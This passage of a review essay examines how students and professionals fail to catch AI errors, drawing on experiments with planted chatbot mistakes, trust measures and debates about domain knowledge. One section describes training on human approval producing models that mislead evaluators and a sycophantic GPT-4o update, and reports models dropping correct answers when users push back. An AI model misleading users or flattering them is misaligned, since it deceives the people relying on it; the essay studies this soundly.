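There are good reasons to think students overstate how much they check AI answers. Teachers and universities tell them to check. Even Kasetsart's guide to its own platform advises users to review the references from its research tool, which it describes as the most reliable. Fan and Liu acknowledge that faulty memory and social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, may have affected their results. They also found that students who rated their own academic performance highly reported more responsible AI use (a correlation of .41). This may be because stronger students are more careful, or because people who describe themselves favourably in one answer also do so in others.

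Students manage how their AI use looks to others. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), based on 19 interviews with computing students, most described hiding their use from classmates and instructors, sometimes by closing tabs or dimming the screen. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) warns that surveys may underestimate AI use for this reason. The same wish to look good could lead students to overstate in surveys how much they check AI answers.

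One study suggests that students may answer anonymous surveys more honestly than this implies. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 474 students at a liberal arts college reported their own AI use and estimated how many of their peers use AI. People have less reason to misreport what others do, so a much higher estimate for peers would suggest that students were hiding their own use. The two figures were close, with 62 percent reporting that they used AI at least occasionally and an average estimate of 64.5 percent for peers. The questions did not match exactly, since the one about peers covered regular use for schoolwork. No similar study has tested whether students are as honest about checking AI answers.

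Unflattering answers are more believable because few students would gain by falsely claiming to be careless. The 19 percent in the Policy Institute's survey who said they rarely or never check are therefore probably a minimum. In Ibitoye and Popoola's survey, 35.48 percent agreed that they sometimes copy or rely on AI output without fully understanding it. That figure needs more caution because all the percentages they give for these questions about difficulties are exact multiples of one thirty-first, which fits 31 respondents much better than the 166 they say completed the items.

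Even honest students cannot report errors they never noticed. The student with the tax question knows about the error only because it eventually came to light. The Policy Institute found that 85 percent of student users had met a problem in AI content they used, but that figure includes bland writing and the wrong tone. Only 37 percent reported factual errors. Some of the students who reported none may have received accurate answers, while others may have missed the mistakes.

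The best test would compare what students say about checking with records of what the same students do. No published study seems to have done this, and Fan and Liu call for research that includes logs of students' AI use. They cite Luo and Yin's study of 11 students' real AI conversations over a semester, in which students actively directed the AI or challenged its output in only 12 percent of dialogues. That seems low compared with a 91.6 percent endorsement of verification, but the figures come from different students, and a student who doubts an answer may check a textbook without challenging the chatbot.

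A chat log would not show whether a student checked an answer against a textbook or by calculating on paper. Researchers would need to record the whole screen or choose a task in which checking leaves a trace. Programming is a good candidate because the software students use to write code can record whether they ran their code before handing it in.

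## What do learners do when the AI is wrong, and why?

When an AI gives students wrong advice in an experiment, they usually follow it. In the Python study by Pitts and colleagues, the 432 students accepted an average of 86.03 percent of the six flawed recommendations and rejected only 2.37 percent of the eight sound ones.

Their combined score makes this look better than it is. Students correctly accepted or rejected 61.77 percent of all recommendations, but a student who accepted every one would have scored 8 out of 14, or 57.1 percent. The students' own judgement added less than five percentage points, or about two-thirds of one problem.

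Students caught an average of 0.84 of the six errors and wrongly rejected 0.19 of the eight sound recommendations. They rarely doubted the chatbot, rejecting about one recommendation each, but roughly four in five of those rejections were justified. Students varied widely in how often they accepted flawed advice (the standard deviation was 25.52 points), so a minority probably caught several errors while many caught none.

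Some students might have made the same mistakes without the chatbot. Everyone in the experiment saw its recommendations, so there was no comparison group of students working alone. Pitts and colleagues counted a recommendation as accepted whenever the student's final answer matched it, even if the student had misread the code independently. The chatbot was also wrong on 43 percent of the problems, far more often than a current chatbot would be on beginners' Python. Students who expected it to be as accurate as the chatbots they normally use had good reason to accept most of its answers. Still, each problem was a short block of code that students could trace by hand, so they could have found the errors.

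### Does trust make students accept errors?

Students who trusted the chatbot more relied on it less appropriately (r = −.42). Trust accounts for about 17 percent of the differences between students' scores. Each extra point on the seven-point trust scale went with a score 3.65 percentage points lower, or about half a problem. Hardly anyone rejected sound advice, so the lower scores mostly reflect that trusting students caught fewer of the six errors.

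Pitts and colleagues also looked for an ideal middle level of trust, at which students would accept good advice and still catch bad advice, but did not find one. Scores fell fastest between low and moderate trust, then more slowly, and never rose again.

The researchers describe trust as a driver of over-acceptance, but they asked about trust after the task, so the order of their measurements doesn't support this. A student who had just noticed the chatbot getting several loops wrong would sensibly report less trust in it. Low trust may have helped students catch errors, catching errors may have lowered their trust, or both, and the study can't separate these effects. Asking about trust beforehand would have helped, and an experiment that raised trust in one randomly chosen group would help more.

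The link between trust and reliance was stronger among students who rated themselves high in AI literacy or need for cognition. In the fitted model, students with high AI literacy are about 3.9 points above those with low AI literacy when trust is low (one standard deviation below average), but this difference disappears when trust is high. Students with high need for cognition have an advantage of about 3.0 points at low trust and a small disadvantage at high trust.

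Pitts and colleagues suggest that knowing about AI (AI literacy) and enjoying hard thinking (need for cognition) help students who are already cautious, but that even these students stop checking once they trust the system. Because of when the researchers asked about trust, the results could also mean that students who know more about AI lower their trust further after they notice a mistake. The evidence for either reading is thin. The researchers tested four characteristics, so a strict correction lowers the significance threshold to .0125. AI literacy (*p* = .014) narrowly misses it, and need for cognition (*p* = .040) misses it clearly.

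### Adults follow wrong answers too

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) has the comparison group that the Python study lacks. Its three experiments, with a small extra online sample, included 1,372 people. Shaw and Nave did not set out to study students, but a university laboratory recruited some of the participants, and those people may have been students.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known original puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could use or ignore a chatbot based on GPT-4o that appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

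The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0 percent correctly when the chatbot was set to be right, and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

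Many of the people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, since people got these puzzles wrong more than half the time without AI. But the fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent shows that the chatbot also misled people who would otherwise have been right.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2 percent of the time. The data don't show how much they scrutinised those answers, because someone who thought hard about a wrong explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied it. People who reported more trust in AI followed wrong answers more often, which matches the result for students. However, Shaw and Nave also asked about trust after the task, so their result has the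 same weakness.

### People with AI rarely say "I don't know"

People who cannot tell whether an AI's answer is right can still decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI changes that decision. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 adults from an online research panel six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

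Participants chose whether to see the AI's answer in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the last one (experiment 4). Some groups gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
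| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The share of correct answers fell by more than half in every unpaid comparison, so many participants must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. If they had used the AI only when they had no answer of their own, the share would have stayed about the same.

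Marcoccia and colleagues argue that taking the AI's advice cannot be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Even under the payment rule, answering pays on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and people used to accurate chatbots could reasonably have expected more than that. The researchers found that several stronger models often answered the easier film questions correctly. The experiments show that wrong advice reduces both correct answers and admissions of ignorance. They do not show that people were foolish to take the advice, or that they would decline to answer as rarely if they knew the AI's record.

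### Students' own chats look different

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to errors, but not how often students encounter them. Researchers have to measure that in real coursework, where nobody controls the chatbot's answers.

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, analysed 315 conversations from autumn 2023, in which 182 students used ChatGPT-4 while answering quiz questions in mathematics, science, economics and public health. The counts in their table of outcomes combine as follows:

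| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Student followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Right but not relevant | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

These students followed just over half of the wrong answers, compared with 86 percent in the Python experiment. Under-reliance, or not following good advice, was almost absent from that experiment but common here. The students did not follow 38 percent of the right and relevant answers, and in 46 of those 81 cases they then got the quiz question wrong.

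Several things could explain the difference. The students were new to ChatGPT, which had just replaced the human peers they usually worked with. They also had to ask for help themselves, while the Python students received a recommended answer to every problem. Following advice can also mean something looser in an open conversation, because a student still has to carry out a method the chatbot explains.

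The figure for wrong answers is also uncertain. An AI model, GPT-4o, labelled whether each ChatGPT answer was right and whether the student followed it. Its labels matched human judgements more than 85 percent of the time on a small check sample, so a fair number of the 56 cases could be mislabelled. In 17 of the 30 conversations where students followed a wrong answer, they still answered the quiz question correctly. The errors may not have mattered for the quiz, or some of the labels may be wrong.

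When students followed a correct, relevant answer from ChatGPT, they still got the question wrong about as often as they got it right (66 conversations versus 65). One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT gave it correctly. The student then divided by 20, apparently the temperature in degrees Celsius, instead of 293, the temperature in kelvin. Checking whether ChatGPT was right would not have prevented this mistake.

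*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) suggests that students now notice very few errors in everyday use. At the University of Sydney, 145 first-year software engineering students kept journals of their work with AI over a semester. They recorded 962 exchanges and rated the AI's output "perfect" in 82 percent of them. They described stepping in 172 times. Of those cases, 29 involved something they considered incorrect, which is 3 percent of all exchanges. In 128 cases, the answer was too general, too complicated or otherwise unsuited to the project.

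That 3 percent includes only the errors students noticed, since nobody graded the AI's answers. Students also had a reason to overlook flaws, because the journal form required a written explanation for any rating below "perfect". The course was mostly about design and requirements, where an unsuitable suggestion is more likely than a false one. Even so, the journals make it doubtful that accepting or rejecting a false answer is the main decision students face. Adapting a plausible answer to a particular task also takes judgement, and experiments like the Python study do not measure that skill.

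In real chats, students often use AI replies passively. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the chat logs of 79 web programming students with records of how they edited their code. In the most common pattern, 44 percent of interactions, students asked for generic help or a complete answer and used the reply as given, for example by pasting it in. The analysis did not cover whether the AI's code was correct, so some of this copying may not have harmed the program, though it may still have harmed the student's learning.

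### Checking costs effort

The simplest explanation for over-reliance is that checking takes effort and often doesn't seem worth it. Pitts and colleagues draw on an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, often without realizing it. If this is right, people should accept fewer AI errors when accuracy matters more to them or when checking is easier.

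Payment combined with feedback reduced over-reliance but didn't come close to eliminating it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned $0.20 and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had answered correctly. Those participants rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong chatbot answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. The feedback could have shown them that the chatbot made mistakes, so the money may explain little of the improvement.

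Marcoccia and colleagues changed the payment without adding such feedback. Among people with AI, the change raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments, while among people without AI it raised accuracy in only one. Some participants with AI therefore seem to have had knowledge that they did not use until they were paid for accuracy. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the numbers are clear.

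Paid participants with AI still did much worse than paid participants without it. In the third experiment, the payment rule implies an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, and about 3 cents without it. We may not learn much about a final exam or a job from stakes this small, but the results show that people can accept an answer even when they have a direct financial reason to doubt it.

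Payment also made people ask for the AI's answer less often, 4.53 times instead of 5.27 across six questions. In the last experiment, where everyone had to see the answer, payment made people override it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the films, so the results show less reliance on the AI but not necessarily more checking.

A pilot study, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compared easy and hard checks more directly. It gave 21 adults AI recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. One recommendation broke a requirement that participants could see in the instructions, and another misstated a fact from a source. Six people found the broken requirement, but only one found the factual error. With 21 people this is weak evidence, but the difference is in the direction the effort account predicts.

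In Shaw and Nave's study, people followed about the same share of the chatbot's wrong answers with a 30-second limit per question (72.3 percent) as without one (74.6 percent). If people followed the chatbot mainly to save time, the limit should have raised that share. Instead, it made people less likely to reject a wrong answer and replace it with the right one. Time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to correct the chatbot more than their willingness to doubt it.

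Students under pressure seem to want answers quickly. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that students' messages to chatbots became 36 to 96 percent shorter during assessments. When a chatbot offered guidance instead of an answer, students ignored it in 49.0 percent of cases, rephrased the question to get around it in 20.8 percent, and asked outright for the answer in 18.3 percent. These figures show a preference for speed, but they don't show that students missed errors, since a student can ask for an answer and then check it.

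### Fluent and longer answers seem more accurate

Even students who want to check an answer need some sign that it might be wrong, and the wording rarely gives them one. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, some students described wrong answers as convincing and sophisticated. A chatbot can also misread the question and give an accurate response that doesn't answer it, which a student who checks only the facts will overlook.

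In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that presentation affects judgement, because the researchers changed the explanations themselves.

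In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question. They were about as confident when the chatbot had been set to give a wrong answer as when it had been set to give a right one. The chatbot explained both in the same assured style. Shaw and Nave did not vary that style, so they can't say how much of people's confidence came from the explanations and how much came from the puzzles, whose wrong answers feel right anyway.

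### Does satisfaction lead to trust?

The main experiment in *Is That Clear?* supports the idea that a pleasant conversation might lead people to accept a chatbot's mistakes, but not that it does so by making them trust the chatbot more. The researchers asked 180 adults to judge recommendations for decisions such as finding an apartment or booking a group dinner. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing an installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week away.

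People who had answered the questions were more satisfied and felt that the chatbot understood them better. They accepted 52 percent of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 percent in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76 against 61 percent) and read each recommendation for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group. But their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Feeling understood may have made them read less carefully without changing what they thought of AI.

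The questions also drew people's attention away from mistakes in the parts of the decision they had been asked about. Participants accepted 60 percent of recommendations with such mistakes, compared with 43 percent when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, someone whose preference for self-installation the chatbot had just followed might be less likely to object if it then got the delivery date wrong.

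Suspecting a mistake did little to stop participants from accepting it. After the experiment, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether participants had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had accepted the flawed paragraph 24 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for those who said they had only suspected a problem and 92 percent for those who had noticed nothing. Some people may have claimed a suspicion in hindsight. But if their reports are roughly right, telling people to be sceptical will not be enough, because they need a specific objection before they act on their doubts.

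Of these 180 participants, 143 said that in daily life they always or often compare options and check details themselves when working with AI. They were adults from an online panel, but their answers are another reason to be cautious when students report that they usually check.

### AI help makes people more confident in their answers

People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it, and AI raises confidence even when it lowers accuracy. In the unpaid groups of Marcoccia and colleagues' second film experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28 percent of the questions right. People with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 on average but got 10 percent right.

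The puzzle experiments show a smaller effect. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot rated their confidence at 65.3 percent but were right only 45.8 percent of the time, so they were already overconfident. With the chatbot, which was wrong on about half of the questions, confidence rose to 77.0 percent and accuracy to about 51 percent. People who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident, so they showed little sign of noticing how unreliable the chatbot was.

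Marcoccia and colleagues compare this to earlier research on internet search, in which looking things up led people to overrate how well they could explain them. People may confuse what they can find with what they know. A less worrying explanation is that participants were reporting their confidence in the AI. Someone who thinks chatbots get film questions right three times in four would sensibly choose a number near 75, without overrating their own knowledge of films. Under either explanation, people see no need to check the answer. The remedies would differ, however, because learning how often the AI is wrong would correct people's confidence only if the second explanation is right.

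### Training on human approval can reward convincing mistakes

Some of the causes lie in how companies train the models. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that this second model scores highly.

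This method has a weakness, because people can reward accuracy only when they recognise it. If a wrong answer looks right to them, training reinforces it, along with whatever made it look right, such as a confident tone or a tidy explanation. Training could therefore produce the kind of errors that students find hardest to catch.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made people approve of more answers without making the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems.

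Later work has weakened that result. In 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious bugs in the paper's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they no longer found evidence for the original claim. They still accept the general argument that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. The size of the effect in a normally trained chatbot is therefore unknown, and the figures of 24 and 18 points are poor estimates of it.

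In a clearer case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used by millions of people, in April 2025 because it made the chatbot agree with users too readily. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept this tendency in check. This fault is different from explaining a wrong answer well, but both can result from training on what people like.

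In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, students who try to correct a chatbot describe models that repeat the same error, and others that apologise and appear to accept whatever the student proposes. The paper cites a study by Fanous and colleagues (2025) for the claim that models abandon correct answers in about 59 percent of cases when a user challenges them. But that is close to the study's figure for all changes of answer under challenge, and most of those were from wrong to right. Models changed from right to wrong in about 15 percent of cases. At that rate, a student who challenges a correct answer will still sometimes get an apology and a wrong answer.

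## Can a learner judge an answer in a subject they do not know?

A learner who does not know a subject can still catch some of a chatbot's errors, mainly those they can find by using a computer, doing a calculation or checking a reliable source. Only someone who knows the subject would notice the others. How many errors fall into each group matters for teaching, and is part of a debate about critical thinking that began decades before chatbots.

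### Does critical thinking depend on the subject?

The philosopher John McPeck argued in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) that thinking is always thinking about something, and that what counts as a good reason differs between chemistry, history and law. He therefore thought that people learn to think critically about chemistry by learning chemistry, and that it makes little sense to teach critical thinking as a separate subject.

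Some psychologists hold a similar view because of how memory works. Chalkbeat's *In the era of AI, schools want students to think critically* (2026) quotes the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham, who wrote in 2020 that "domain knowledge is a crucial driver of thinking skill." People can keep track of only a few new facts at once, so someone who has to look up every third term soon loses track of an argument, while someone who already knows the terms can consider whether it holds. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about a feature in *Nature*, reports that the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner also thinks no single form of critical thinking fits every subject. The article gives the example of a neurologist, who may not be good at judging heart cases.

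Robert Ennis, another philosopher, defined critical thinking as reasonable, reflective thinking about what to believe or do, without mentioning any subject. He agreed that subject knowledge matters but held that some principles carry over between subjects, such as giving less weight to a source that has something to gain. McPeck's premise doesn't rule this out. People always drive on a particular road, yet those who learn in one town can mostly drive in the next. Only evidence about people can show whether the ability to judge claims carries over in the same way.

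The best-known evidence that it does comes from Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. Most of the historians and students stayed on a site and studied it, and a professional design or an official-sounding name often misled them. The fact-checkers soon left the site to see what others said about the organisation behind it, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in less time, even though historians evaluate sources for a living. A defender of McPeck could call the fact-checkers' knowledge of which outlets are reliable and how lobby groups present themselves domain knowledge, but it helped them with topics they had never studied, which is most of what Ennis has to show.

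Lateral reading is harder to use on a chatbot. A reader can look up the reputation of a website's owner, but a chatbot's answer has no such owner, so the learner has to look up the claim itself. This works for a date, a drug interaction or a legal rule, because someone has published it, but not for a step in the solution to a student's own homework problem.

Teachers disagree about what this means for schools. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Chalkbeat that because of AI, children have to learn how to think and solve problems, and that some facts in social studies may have to go. Jessie Roeder, who teaches computer science in New York, said that people must know enough to say "wait a second, this is BS."

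### Novices check when an answer clashes with what they know

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 177 college students and adult learners a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Participants also had an online textbook and search engines, and they could earn a small bonus by reporting errors with a button under each reply. These conditions should have favoured general checking skills. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, and that those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those whose chatbot made none.

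The participants had everything a lateral reader needs, so this result is evidence that access to good sources is not enough. Some never started checking, so it doesn't show that they were unable to use those sources. These participants compared the chatbot's answer with what they already knew and saw no reason to look further if nothing clashed. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better because they themselves were new to the topic. In both cases, people who knew little statistics had no sign that they should open the textbook. A learner who looked up every answer wouldn't need such a sign, but would save little time by asking the chatbot.

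Participants who knew less about statistics lost more accuracy on the practice problems. But the groups that Stevens News describes as less likely to report errors are people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers. Prior knowledge may have helped people answer correctly without helping them spot errors, for example because they could solve some problems without asking the chatbot. The study was also quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups of participants may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

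Students commonly start by comparing an AI answer with what they already know. All 21 upper-secondary students interviewed for *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* did this in science. One had memorised photosynthesis from a textbook "backwards and forwards" and saw immediately that an AI had reversed its two stages, but that student was also the one who least needed the explanation.

Medical students observed for *AI in the Classroom* used ChatGPT mainly when they were stuck, on topics where they knew least. It once told them, wrongly, that the drug protamine binds reversibly, and they noticed the error only because a lecture had covered it. Some of the students in *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students* avoided ChatGPT when learning the foundations of a topic because they might not recognise such errors. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026)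 warns that fluent answers can be most persuasive when learners have the least knowledge to challenge them.

*When LLMs Hallucinate*, a 2025 study of mathematics tutoring by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, measured how much difference knowledge makes, which interviews and observation cannot show. The 252 learners took a test before the lesson and were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups received AI-written feedback on twelve problems, and the fourth received none. The feedback was always right for one group, wrong half of the time for another and always wrong for the third. Learners with higher test scores were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. This is better evidence that domain knowledge helps than any self-rating, although learners who know more mathematics may also be better at reasoning in general.

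However, prior knowledge did not change how much the learners gained from the lesson. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those with no feedback. They also took longer and felt more confused, and Steinbach and colleagues think that noticing the errors made them work harder. Feedback that is wrong every time soon looks suspicious, but an ordinary chatbot is right most of the time, so its errors are easier to miss.

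Learners are also more likely to miss especially plausible errors. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations. According to EndoAI (2026), a site that summarises medical research, 82 percent of students given misleading explanations on highly persuasive questions chose the wrong option that the AI recommended, compared with 18 percent of students without AI explanations. On less persuasive questions, the figures were 42 and 23 percent. The students all had roughly the same amount of training, so the difference must come largely from the questions and their explanations.

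### Students who have taken the course can do much better

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), engineering students caught nearly all the errors they were shown. The 38 students surveyed had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each judged four solutions by GPT-5.1 without using AI tools.

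| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 of 38 |

These students accepted 7.9 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 86 percent in the Python experiment by Pitts and colleagues. They also rejected 21.1 percent of the right ones. At those rates, they would do better than someone who accepts every solution, but only if the AI were right less than about 81 percent of the time.

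Coursework probably helped, but the students also had a different task from the Python students, who received advice while trying to solve a problem. These students had to mark a solution as right or wrong, and the survey had already asked how confident they were at detecting AI hallucinations, which would make anyone look for errors. Deutsch and Oca neither tested the students' knowledge nor included students without the coursework, so they can't separate the two explanations. Students who used AI more often did somewhat worse (ρ = −.364), though four questions are a rough measure of ability.

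Telling students to look for errors doesn't always work well. In *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, Dang and Nguyen describe a graded assignment in which 211 second-year students had to identify errors in ChatGPT-3.5's econometrics answers. Only about 20 percent succeeded, although one sentence in the paper gives 20 percent as the share who failed, which conflicts with the rest of the paper. The students were taking the relevant course and had marks at stake. They had to find the specific error, which is harder than judging the answer as a whole and closer to what someone must do to correct it.

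There is also some evidence that general skills help. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, people with more scepticism and digital literacy tended to give more accurate answers, while those with more trust in chatbots and familiarity with them tended to give less accurate ones. But trust helped when the chatbot was right. A sceptic who rejects more answers, right or wrong, will catch more errors without being better at telling which answers are wrong.

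A follow-up experiment supports Ennis more clearly. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners caught more errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot gave shorter answers. A careful reader who doesn't know the subject can often still see that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, if the answer is short enough to keep track of. Learners who got shorter answers did not consult other sources more, so they probably found these errors from the answers alone.

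### Why did programming knowledge matter in one study and not in another?

The results of two experiments at the University of Florida seem to conflict on whether domain knowledge helps. In the pilot, with 50 students, those who rated their programming literacy higher relied on the chatbot more appropriately (*r* = .37). In the follow-up, with 432 students, the correlation was close to zero (*r* = −.04).

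Chance may explain part of the difference. The pilot had only 50 people, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its correlation of .37 runs from about .10 to .59. The interval for the follow-up runs from about −.13 to .05. These ranges don't overlap, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the researchers compared ten questionnaire measures with three kinds of reliance in the pilot, and the largest of thirty correlations usually overstates the true relationship.

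Self-rating can't easily explain the difference between the two experiments, because both asked students to rate their own knowledge with similar questions. It could, however, have hidden a real effect in both. Self-ratings are somewhat informative. In *ExPerT* (2026), people who called themselves proficient or expert in chemistry averaged 7.3 out of 9 on a quiz, while self-described novices averaged 5.1. Students in computing courses probably differ less from one another than experts differ from novices, so modesty and overconfidence would distort their ranking more.

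The tasks don't explain much either, since both experiments used the same mix of sound and flawed recommendations, with the same kinds of flaws. Pitts and colleagues suggest that a broad questionnaire about programming may not capture the narrow skill needed to predict what a short program prints. But if the pilot used the same problems, as its description suggests, that mismatch should have weakened the correlation in the pilot too.

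Higher self-rated programming literacy probably went with recognising good advice more than with rejecting bad advice. In the pilot for *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, students with higher literacy rejected fewer good recommendations (*r* = −.439), but no measure taken before the task, including literacy, was significantly related to accepting bad ones. In the follow-up, hardly anyone rejected good recommendations, so literacy could make little visible difference.

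The follow-up's own figures support this. Good recommendations make up 8/14 of the score and flawed ones 6/14. Multiplying each share by the standard deviation of the matching error rate shows how much it contributes to differences between students:

- under-reliance: 8/14 × 8.27 ≈ 4.7 points
- over-reliance: 6/14 × 25.52 ≈ 10.9 points

Most of the differences in the follow-up's scores therefore came from how often students accepted flawed advice. Literacy did not significantly predict this in the pilot either.

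The experiments may therefore agree on the main question here, since neither found that students who rated their programming knowledge higher caught more errors. The pilot paper describes programming literacy as a protective factor against flawed advice, which goes beyond its results. But with 50 people, a correlation must reach about .28 to be statistically significant, so the pilot can't rule out a moderate effect. A better experiment would first test students' programming skills without AI, then count only the flawed recommendations they catch.

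Students may also have the right knowledge and not use it, as when a student who knows how loops work doesn't trace the loop in an answer. Jin and colleagues compared what web programming students had already mastered with how they used a chatbot, and found similar patterns of reliance whether or not a student knew the material.

### Doctors follow wrong advice too

Even years of professional training do not reliably protect people from a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan as they diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the chatbot's normal advice. The others received advice into which the researchers had inserted errors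 on three of the six cases.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the difference came entirely from the three altered cases, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on each of those. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70 percent of the doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

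The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that these doctors would have done better alone. A doctor who recognized all three errors still had to solve those cases unaided, while doctors in the other group had good advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

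| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. This supports McPeck and Willingham, since all the participants were trained radiologists and the most experienced did best. But when the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than inexperienced ones, and even the most experienced got more than half of the cases wrong. If radiology is typical, one university course won't give students enough knowledge to catch a plausible error reliably.

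### Which checks need knowledge of the subject?

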